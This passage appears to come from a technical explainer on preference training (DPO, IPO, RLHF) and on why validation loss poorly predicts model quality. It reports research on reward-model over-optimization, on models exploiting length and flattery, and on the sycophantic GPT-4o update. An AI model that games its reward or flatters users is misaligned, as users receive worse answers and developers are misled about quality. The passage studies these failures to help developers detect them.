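The result follows because the margin equals $\beta$ times the sum of $c$ and the trained model's log-ratio in favor of the chosen response. The model ranks the two responses correctly when that log-ratio is at least zero, which means the margin is at least $\beta c$.

At the start of training, every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to these values before the order flips:

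| Reference log-ratio $c$ | Margin needed | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |

For a pair with a log-ratio of 20, the loss can fall from 0.693 to just above 0.127 while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

Log-ratios can be much larger than this. In one HH-RLHF comparison, a user thanks the assistant for advice about VPN services. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further tips, and the rejected one is "You're welcome". The log-ratio for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was 457.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$. Training instead raised it well above its starting value, to an average of 3.05 across three runs.

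No sensible model would assign a higher probability to a particular long paragraph than to "You're welcome", so it would be odd to count the paragraph's lower ranking against DPO. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The theorem is more useful for showing what we can't conclude from a falling loss.

IPO has a similar limit, but reducing its loss further doesn't remove it. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's loss reaches zero when the log-odds have moved by 5 from the reference model's toward the chosen response. If the reference model favored the rejected response by 20 in log-odds, a model with zero IPO loss still favors it by 15, or odds of about 3.3 million to one.

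A model that minimized the DPO loss perfectly would, in principle, rank most pairs correctly, but real training stops far from that optimum. Chen and colleagues used comparisons with several human votes to estimate how accurately such a model would rank responses if it also knew the true share of votes for each one. For Zephyr, the median estimate over a range of $\beta$ was 99%, while its actual ranking accuracy on the same data was 42%.

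### What happened to rankings and win rates during training

To see how rankings change during training, Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of model on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They recorded which of 1,000 training comparisons the models ranked correctly before and after. When validation loss was lowest, the models had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy didn't improve substantially until long after validation loss had begun to rise.

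A developer who stops at the lowest validation loss therefore stops before the model has reversed most wrong rankings. Training longer to reverse more of them wouldn't necessarily improve the model's responses. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 responses from the 2.8-billion-parameter model at various points in one epoch of DPO and had a GPT-4 judge compare them with the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

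Win rate began to decline while test loss was still falling, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Early stopping based on test loss would have let training continue past the point where win rate peaked.

The turning point seems to depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point. Chen and colleagues trained more models with a modified loss that varied the reference model's influence. When that influence was strong, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. They suspect that a model far from its reference loses some of the writing ability it gained in pretraining, because the loss rewards separating two fixed texts and doesn't directly preserve fluency. They didn't test this explanation separately, and all the runs used one dataset.

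### Over-optimization of reward models

In RLHF, the language model trains on its own responses, but the reward model that scores them learned from comparisons of earlier responses. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing them against the same reward model by different amounts. People liked the summaries more after light optimization. With heavier optimization, they liked them less and less, though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

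Measuring this curve precisely with human judges would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true scores. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth for validation, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and measured the true score.

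They expressed the result in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, the true scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The constant $a$ describes the initial gain, and $b$ describes how quickly over-optimization reduces it. Setting the slopes to zero gives peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

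For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so one can work out the true score for any $n$. With made-up constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, it would develop like this:

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. The formulas are only fits to data, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold close to the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

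Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more comparisons also helped. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons instead of one left the true score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the true score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

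### Why held-out comparisons miss over-optimization

The response with the higher true score always won, so the labels contained no mistakes, and memorizing mistakes can't explain these curves. But the small reward models were still imperfect copies of the large one, and optimization led to responses that they scored differently from the large model.

Some of the shortfall would occur even if the errors were the same everywhere. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true score only 1 point above average, because half the advantage is expected to come from noise. Higher-scoring responses would still be better on average, so this kind of error slows progress but doesn't reverse it.

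Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to a change in the responses. Suppose the training responses have between 50 and 300 words, and the longer ones are better. A reward model that just scores answers higher for being longer would do well on held-out pairs in that range. Reinforcement learning against this model will produce 1,000-word answers even if quality declines beyond 300 words. No held-out pair contains an answer that long, so adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

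Validation loss can still help to compare reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. But among Coste and colleagues' five models, small differences in loss didn't match differences in robustness, which suggests that this is only a rough trend.

### The same curve without a reward model

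Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops widening a margin once it is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

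With all three methods, win rate tended to rise and then fall as the models moved away from the reference. When a small $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, most runs with the largest model peaked after a quarter of the first epoch. Repeating the data can't have caused the decline that followed, since the models hadn't yet seen any comparison twice. Zephyr, a model of about the same size, improved over three epochs, so an early peak isn't inevitable.

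The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, and the largest was more robust. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other methods, and showed little or no decline with the largest model. This supports the case for finite margins, but it doesn't make IPO safe in general, since likelihood displacement also occurred with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the formula's good fit doesn't prove that DPO and RLHF fail for the same reason.

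The usual training measurements were poor predictors of response quality. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO, the two had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models scored higher on both. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

Part of the decline involved length. Implicit rewards tracked the number of words in a response more closely in smaller models. They also tracked length more closely when a large $\beta$ kept the model close to the reference, perhaps because a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. But a penalty on length didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse, so the models also exploited other features.

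### Coverage and pessimism

These failures all involve what theorists call poor coverage. A dataset covers a model well if the responses the model tends to write also occur reasonably often in the data. DPO starts with whatever coverage the dataset provides and can then move probability to responses the dataset doesn't contain. Its usual guarantees require "all-policy" coverage, meaning the data must cover every model that training could produce, which is practically impossible for language models.

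Pessimistic methods need much less data coverage. They discount a high estimated reward if little evidence supports it. In Zhu and colleagues' bandit example, a pessimistic learner would judge each arm by its lowest plausible reward. Arm 1 appears in a thousand comparisons and arm 3 in only one, so the learner would choose arm 1 even if arm 3 had won its single comparison. The guarantees for these methods require only "single-policy" coverage. The trained model will do nearly as well as any model that the data cover well, even if the data cover other models badly.

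Chi-squared preference optimization does this with a stricter penalty for moving away from the reference model. The chi-squared divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, while the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. Suppose a trained model gives a particular response half the time, but the reference model would give it only once in a million tries, and the two models otherwise behave alike. The trained model's KL divergence is about 6, but its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. Concentrating on responses for which there is hardly any evidence therefore brings a very large penalty.

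*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* points out that the guarantee for this method assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. UltraFeedback doesn't meet that assumption, because its responses come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. The paper's own method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), doesn't need those probabilities.

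PEPO splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate adapter on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss that favors smaller margins. It then takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to each response, applies a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results. Suppose three models give one response probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, and another 10%, 12% and 9%. Without the correction, the second response would end up nine times as likely as the first, because all three models give it at least 9%, while one model gives the first only 1%.

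PEPO can produce a response by drawing one from a single model and accepting it with a probability that depends on how much the other models agree. If the models disagree strongly, it may need many attempts. The paper also describes a faster approximation that works token by token.

The proof covers a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, in which PEPO can adjust each probability separately. PEPO improved on DPO in experiments with models of up to 34 billion parameters, which suggests the idea is useful beyond that setting. But pessimism has limits that better engineering won't remove. A guarantee of doing as well as any covered model helps little if the dataset contains no good responses. And if most judges make the same mistake, all the models in the ensemble will learn it and agree.

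### Fresh comparisons on the model's own responses

A more direct way to improve coverage is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. The current model writes responses, judges compare them, and developers continue training with the new labels. Judges then see any strange habits the model has developed, and the next round of training can correct them.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for RLHF. Suppose the model travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the true score becomes

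$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Using $k$ rounds instead of one would raise the true score by $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, one round would give a true score of 2.6 and four rounds would give 4.0. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate, and it can't hold for very many tiny rounds. The estimate also leaves $a$ unchanged, so fresh data wouldn't recover the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

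For DPO, fresh comparisons also weaken the squeezing effect, because the model is fairly likely to write the rejected responses. But the refusal experiment shows that using the model's own responses isn't enough. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses in every pair, and its refusal rate still fell by more than half, because most pairs contained two refusals. A second round might have corrected some of the damage, since a model that refuses only a third of the time would produce many more pairs with one refusal and one compliant response. Instead of relying on a second round, developers can generate more candidates per prompt and keep the pairs that differ in the behavior they care about.

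## What validation loss can and cannot tell about alignment

Collecting new judgments for every version of a model is slow and expensive. Validation loss adds almost no expense because it needs only comparisons the developer already has, so many developers use it to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. How well this works depends on what goes into the loss.

### Taking the loss apart

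Suppose a share $p$ of judges would prefer the first response in a held-out pair, and the model predicts a probability $q$. The expected loss on the pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p) + \Big[p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big]$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the judges' votes, which measures how much they disagree. No model can remove this part of the loss. If 84% of judges would pick the first response, as in the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's labelers, $H(p)$ is 0.44.

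The part in brackets is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and grows as the prediction moves away in either direction. A model that predicts 30% ranks the pair wrongly and has a loss of 1.07. A model that predicts 99% ranks it correctly, but its loss is 0.75, which is higher than the 0.69 of a model that predicts 50% for every pair. A high loss can therefore come from disagreement among judges, wrong rankings, or overconfidence, as in the earlier example of 70 correct rankings out of 100.

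Reward accuracy helps to separate these causes. At the end of Zephyr's log, validation loss was 0.752 and held-out accuracy was 78%. A model with the same rankings but 78% confidence in each would have had a loss of 0.53, so at least 0.22 of Zephyr's loss came from misjudged confidence. The lowest loss in the log was 0.496, at 80% accuracy, and the same calculation for that entry gives 0.50. Correcting the confidence would therefore have removed most of the rise from 0.496 to 0.752. These figures are rough because each logged accuracy covers few pairs.

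Validation loss could mislead a developer even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because the held-out responses usually come from people or other models. The loss measures how training has shifted the model's probabilities for those responses, but the model may never write anything like them. The loss is also calculated as if every label were correct, so if the judges like flattery, a model can lower its validation loss by learning to prefer flattering responses.

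### Loss and behavior in all four combinations

Loss and behavior can move together or apart, and there are published cases of each combination.

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026) put the same number of trainable LoRA parameters either in the middle third of a model's layers or thinly across all layers, then ran one epoch of DPO on 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Adapters in the middle gave a lower held-out loss on both models tested, by 0.0086 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0057 for Llama-3.1-8B. In July 2026 they had language models judge the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

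On Qwen, one judge preferred the model with the lower loss, which won 8.1 percentage points more comparisons than it lost. Two other judges also favored it, but within the margin of error. On Llama, both judges preferred the model with the higher loss, one of them by 7.6 points. The losses differed by only about 1%, and the judges saw responses from just one of three training runs per setting, so chance differences between runs may explain part of these results.

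*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) reports a case in which loss and behavior both got worse, though in SFT rather than preference training. The paper measures pass@100, the share of programming problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, validation loss rose between the second and third epochs and pass@100 fell from 88.4% to 87.2%.

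| | Behavior improved | Behavior got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Validation loss higher** | Zephyr: between one and three epochs of DPO, AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.1% to 90.6% | Fithian and colleagues: between two and three epochs of SFT, pass@100 fell by 1.2 points |
| **Validation loss lower** | Chen, Dong and Zhang: one of three judges preferred the Qwen model with the lower loss | Chen, Dong and Zhang: both judges preferred the Llama model with the higher loss |

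The bottom row compares separate training runs, but the mismatch also occurs within a single run. In the DPO experiments on HH-RLHF described earlier, win rate began to drop while test loss was still falling.

Four cases are too few to show how common each combination is. Early in training, when validation loss falls a long way, responses usually improve too. The loss is a less reliable guide to response quality later, when developers choose between checkpoints whose losses are close together or already rising.

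### A proof that singles out win rate

If validation loss is unreliable, developers need another way to score a model. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which scores make sense if preferences are the only information available, and set two requirements for them.

The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt $x$, a model that always gives response $y$ and an opponent that always gives $y_0$. The model's score must then be $h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$, where $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y_0$ and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. A response that more judges prefer to $y_0$ must therefore score higher.

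The second, prevalence-consistency, requires that responses count in proportion to how often the model writes them. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability $a$ and like model 2 otherwise, its score must be $a$ times model 1's score plus $(1-a)$ times model 2's score. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

A model that writes response A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is a mixture of a model that always writes A and one that always writes B. Against an opponent that always writes C, the second requirement makes the mixture's score 0.7 times the score of "always A" plus 0.3 times the score of "always B", and the first requirement fixes both scores. If 80% of judges prefer A to C, 40% prefer B to C, and $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the mixture's score is $0.7\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.4 = 0.68$.

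One can split any model into models that always give a single response, and do the same with the opponent and the prompts. The score must therefore be

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y_0}p_0(y_0\mid x)\;h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often each prompt occurs and $p_0$ is the opponent. Conversely, every score of this form meets both requirements. When $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula is the ordinary win rate.

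Validation loss, reward accuracy and ranking accuracy on a fixed set of pairs all fail the second requirement, because they give a pair the same weight whether the model writes such responses constantly or never.

The proof does not specify $h$, and the choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model always writes a response that 60% of judges prefer to the opponent's. Half the time, another model writes a response that 99% prefer, and the other half it writes one that only 15% prefer. The first model has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57%. If $h$ is the logarithm of the odds, which is what RLHF maximizes under the Bradley–Terry model, the second model scores higher, 1.43 to 0.41.

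### Why a lower DPO loss need not raise the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. One is that DPO trains on fixed pairs, so a model can get better at separating the two responses in a pair while shifting probability to a worse response outside the dataset, as in the earlier examples of likelihood displacement. Sampling the pairs from the starting model doesn't solve this, because the model's responses change during training while the pairs stay fixed.

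The other reason applies even if developers draw new pairs at every step. The DPO loss measures how well the model's probability ratios predict the judges' votes, while win rate measures how often the judges prefer its responses. In one of their examples, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. Each pair contains one response from the trained model and one from the starting model, and $\beta$ is 1.

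| | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | DPO loss | Win rate against the start | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| Model 1 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 |

Model 1 has the lower loss, yet it wins less often and has moved slightly further from the starting model. Model 2 has almost stopped writing C, the worst response, which helps its win rate. But its probability ratios imply a 97% chance that B beats C, when the true figure is 60%, and its average loss on such pairs is 1.44. Model 1's ratios imply a 15% chance, which gets the order wrong, but its loss on those pairs is only 1.22, because the loss penalizes Model 2's overconfidence more than Model 1's wrong ranking.

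The example shows that the mismatch is possible, but it is small here. Both trained models have a lower loss and a much higher win rate than the starting model, so the mismatch only affects the choice between the two trained models.

In practice, optimizing win rate directly can still produce a worse model than DPO, whose loss matches win rate imperfectly. Zhang and Ranganath optimized win rate directly with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, using 72 combinations of dataset, $h$, penalty strength and method of estimating preferences. Training loss tracked win rate better than any of these design choices did. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Some runs ended below 50% even though the trained judge model that evaluated them had also supplied their training labels. Zhang and Ranganath attribute these results to the difficulty of the optimization.

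### Whether win rate measures alignment

Zhang and Ranganath claim only that win rate is the right score "based on preference data alone". Whether it also measures alignment depends on how well their two requirements fit what people want from a model.

Preference-consistency treats the judges' preferences as correct, even when they favor worse behavior. In the GPT-4o case, users preferred the sycophantic update in trials, so a higher win rate accompanied worse behavior. The requirement also ignores how much harm a response could do. Two responses that each lose 99% of comparisons get the same score, even if one is dull and the other would poison someone.

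Prevalence-consistency requires averaging, and rare disasters barely change an average. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses and is otherwise identical to a safe model. Their win rates would differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, would have only an 8% chance of producing a dangerous response. An engineer who cares about the worst case would reject prevalence-consistency and search for such responses deliberately.

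Averaging also rules out scores that depend on several attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two tries. Under a mixture rule, its score would be 50%, the average of the scores of a model that is always right and one that is always wrong. Pass@100 is therefore not a form of win rate, though it is a sensible goal for a programmer who can test every attempt automatically.

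Win rate also depends on the prompts and the opponent, both of which the developer chooses. A model can win often on everyday questions and still behave badly on requests that the prompts don't cover. So win rate is a better measure than validation loss of how much judges like a model's responses, but it measures alignment only to the extent that the judges and prompts represent what the developers intended.

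### Imitation training past the best validation loss

The best-documented cases of models improving while their validation loss rises come from SFT. These cases are only indirect evidence about DPO or reward models, because SFT trains models to imitate example responses rather than learn from preferences, and its validation loss measures how well they predict held-out example responses.

InstructGPT's validation loss began to rise after one epoch of SFT, but training for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts improved its reward-model scores and human ratings. OpenAI chose the final SFT models by their reward-model scores on validation prompts. It also used a falling learning rate and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both may have limited the harm from repeating the data so many times.

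*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) measured how much worse a model would have performed if its checkpoint had been chosen by validation loss. A 3-billion-parameter student model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It trained on demonstrations from a much larger teacher model, with one to four demonstrations for each of 1,000 questions. After every epoch, the researchers computed the student's loss on the teacher's demonstrations for 818 other tasks and had the student answer 3,000 new questions on its own.

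Validation loss was logged in 11 runs that used only full demonstrations. In 10 of them, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the student's success rate always peaked in the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss instead of the one with the highest success rate would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. In the run with the largest gap, the student answered 45.4% of questions correctly after one epoch and 52.1% after six.

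These gaps are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers measured them on the same questions they used to pick the best checkpoint. Each success rate had a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so picking the highest of several similar checkpoints could add around a point by luck. That might explain a good part of a 2-point gap, but not of a 6.7-point gap.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. It fell to nearly zero over each run, so the checkpoint after one epoch came from a model that was still changing quickly. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared a model pretrained on 40 billion tokens with a complete learning-rate schedule to a checkpoint taken at the same point in a longer pretraining run. After identical SFT, the model with the complete schedule solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a math test within 16 tries, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%.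 Some of the improvement after the first epoch in the agent study may therefore come from the falling learning rate and not from seeing the data again.

### Why imitation can improve while its loss rises

One common explanation for the gap between loss and behavior is exposure bias. During training, the student always continues from text that the teacher wrote. When it acts alone, it continues from its own text, including its mistakes. If it makes a mistake at 5% of steps, it will make at least one in 23% of five-step tasks and 92% of fifty-step tasks. The teacher's demonstrations may never show how to recover from these mistakes, and validation loss on them can't measure whether the student has learned to recover.

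*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* offers some evidence that this matters. The researchers let the student start a task, had the teacher take over for a few steps, and added those steps to the training data. On command-line tasks, three teacher steps per takeover raised the student's score by 7.7 points. The trained student also scored 5.4 points higher than the best model trained only on full demonstrations, at 83% lower teacher cost.

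Overconfidence can explain why behavior would improve as validation loss gets worse, whereas exposure bias explains only why the two can differ. Qi and colleagues point out that models are often miscalibrated after post-training, so a lower validation loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

A result from Zhang and Ranganath about SFT on chosen responses shows how overconfidence could even help. Suppose a model writes a good response half the time and a poor one the other half, and judges always prefer the good one. If developers sample two responses to each prompt and keep the winner, 75% of the winners are good, since the winner is poor only when both are. Two later models might learn from these winners as follows:

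| | Good responses | Validation loss | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of the winners | 75% | 0.56 | 62.5% |
| Overconfident model | 95% | 0.79 | 72.5% |

Perfect imitation of the winners gives the lowest possible loss, but it also reproduces the poor responses among them. The overconfident model exaggerates the most common pattern, which in this example is the good one. The theorem behind the example gives the win rate of perfect imitation as 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the original model's responses, of each response's average chance of winning. Perfect imitation therefore gains little when the original responses are all about equally good.

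Real SFT runs may improve for this reason when most of their examples are good, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Exaggeration would do harm if the most common pattern were bad.

### When the loss was informative

The overconfident model in the table has a higher win rate but less variety. In two studies where variety mattered, validation loss was a good indicator.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) asked which SFT model to choose as the starting point for reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on worked math solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and tested the models on seven math benchmarks.

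With more epochs of SFT, the models' scores before reinforcement learning kept improving while validation loss rose. But the models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. In one case, eight epochs gave better scores than two after SFT and worse ones at the end. Predictions from validation loss ranked the final models much more accurately than predictions from their scores after SFT:

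| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with final result, Llama | Rank correlation with final result, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved in one try after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss after SFT | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Share of problems solved within 64 tries after SFT | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction of the order. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and makes progress only if at least one is correct. A model that has settled on one approach may fail every attempt, which would explain why the number of problems solved within 64 tries predicts the result so well. Validation loss is probably predictive because it rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to other valid solutions.

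Kang and colleagues warn against using validation loss to choose between SFT datasets. For example, a model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on a validation set of long ones simply because the solutions look different. How often a model solved problems within 64 tries remained a good predictor for comparing datasets, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

Fithian and colleagues wanted a model to produce varied solutions. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write five solutions to each programming problem, showing it the earlier ones each time and asking for something different. Then they trained it on each solution as if it had been the only one. They kept the epoch with the lowest loss on held-out problems and checked this choice against pass@100. On HumanEval+, another set of programming problems, they got these results:

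| Epoch | Validation loss | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 0.389 | 96.3% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 95.5% |

The epoch with the lowest validation loss scored best on HumanEval+ and tied for best on MBPP+, where it was the first epoch. But the differences between epochs are very small. On HumanEval+, the second and third epochs differ by about one problem out of 164. On MBPP+, the drop at the third epoch is four or five problems out of 378, only just larger than the margin of error. The choice of epoch mattered far less than the method, which raised pass@100 by more than ten points on both sets.

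Validation loss therefore seems most useful when the goal depends on the full range of a model's answers, and less useful when only its typical answer matters. Something similar could hold for DPO, since the squeezing effect also concentrates probability on a few answers. But DPO's loss depends on the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not on how likely either response is, so it may not reveal a drop in variety that SFT loss would. The evidence is weaker still for reward models, as the earlier results on over-optimization showed.

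### What to check instead

Each of the usual alternatives to validation loss covers part of the problem:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward accuracy | wrong rankings of existing responses | overconfidence, and the quality of new responses |
| Calibration | predictions that are too confident or too cautious | whether the model distinguishes good from bad at all |
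| KL divergence from the reference model | how far the model has moved | whether it has moved in a good direction |
| Probability of chosen responses | likelihood displacement | where the lost probability went |
| Win rate on new responses | what judges think of the model's own writing | rare failures, untested prompts and errors the judges share |
| Tests on other kinds of prompt | abilities or safeguards lost outside the training data | any kind of prompt that nobody thought to test |

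To check calibration, a developer can group held-out pairs by the model's confidence and see how often the labels agree with its rankings. When the model is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. A model that predicts 50% for every pair can pass this test without having learned anything, so calibration is useful only together with accuracy.

KL divergence and the probability of chosen responses work best as warnings. Both change whenever training has any effect, including a good one. A sudden jump in either is a reason to read some of the model's responses. In the refusal experiments described earlier, reading them would have revealed the problem immediately.

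Win rate on new responses is the most direct check of the six, but it needs many prompts. If two checkpoints each win about half their comparisons on separate sets of 805 prompts, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with reasonable confidence would take around 5,000 prompts per checkpoint, though using the same prompts for both can reduce this.

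The choice of judge also matters. Chen, Dong and Zhang compared GPT-5.5's verdicts with the majority view of three people, allowing ties. The two matched on 49% of prompts for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The three people also wrote the paper, and they read the responses in Chinese translation, which may explain some of the disagreement. As a safeguard, the judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

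A reward model that wasn't used in training can be a cheaper judge. Qi and colleagues trained many variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and scored their answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. On most tests, the correlation between the average score and the share of correct answers was between 0.62 and 0.84, but it was low on one test of common-sense questions. A developer shouldn't use the same reward model for training and for choosing a checkpoint, because over-optimization raises its scores without improving the responses.

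The same experiments show why tests should include prompts unlike the training data. Qi and colleagues ran SFT on 100,000 math problems for up to 32 epochs. Accuracy on math tests rose until about the eighth epoch and then leveled off, but accuracy on code, logic, tables and common-sense questions peaked after two to four epochs and then declined. A developer who tested only math would have trained for at least twice as long as was best for the other tasks.

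A developer can use the quick checks to discard clearly bad checkpoints and save the judging budget for the rest. Because the learning rate affects the result, it makes sense to include the final checkpoints of both short and long runs, as the agent study did with runs of three, five and seven epochs. The last comparison should use prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint, since the winner's lead over many others is usually partly due to luck.

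## Whether the values learned are the ones intended

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same judges as the training comparisons, so they contain the same kinds of mistakes. A model can't learn to predict random mistakes, but it can learn to repeat consistent ones. If it does, it scores better on held-out data than a model that has learned what the developers intended.

### Random errors and shared errors

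Suppose two groups of judges label the same pairs, and each group gets 80% of them right. The first group's mistakes are random. In the second group, everyone makes the same mistake. In a fifth of the pairs the worse response flatters the user, and these judges prefer it. Two reward models that always give their preferred response an 80% chance of winning would get these results on held-out pairs:

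| Response the reward model prefers | Random errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The better one | 80% accuracy, loss 0.50 | 80% accuracy, loss 0.50 |
| The flattering one, or the better one if neither flatters | 68% accuracy, loss 0.67 | 100% accuracy, loss 0.22 |

The first model has the lower validation loss when errors are random, but the flattering model does when errors are shared. The flattering model's loss could then fall almost to zero if it became more confident.

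The theory of benign overfitting covers only errors that average out. If judges share an error, more comparisons from them would teach a model that error more reliably rather than average it out.

A shared error can be much weaker than this and still matter. Suppose judges pick a flattering response over an equally good plain one 60% of the time. The earlier formula for the optimal policy implies that training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of flattery by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that flattered users in half of its responses before training would do so in 98% afterward, even though the reward model predicts the judges' choices correctly. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this pattern.

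Developers can also introduce shared errors themselves, by labeling responses according to how they produced them. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to Cantonese. They generated half of their candidate responses with an added instruction to be extremely detailed, expecting these to be better. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the smaller model's responses, and the plain one scored higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. The team based its labels on measured scores. If they had instead labeled the detailed responses as chosen, about 73% of the labels on untied prompts would have been wrong by this judge's standard, and every wrong label would have favored verbosity.

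### Length as a substitute for quality

A model can learn the wrong rule even from correct labels. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. One model learns to prefer longer answers and memorizes the exceptions. Another learns what makes an answer better, but 10% of its labels are wrong at random, and it memorizes those. If memorized labels have no effect on other pairs, the two models score as follows:

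| What the model learned | Training pairs | Held-out pairs | Correctly labeled pairs in which length and quality are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Better is better | 100% | 90% | 100% |

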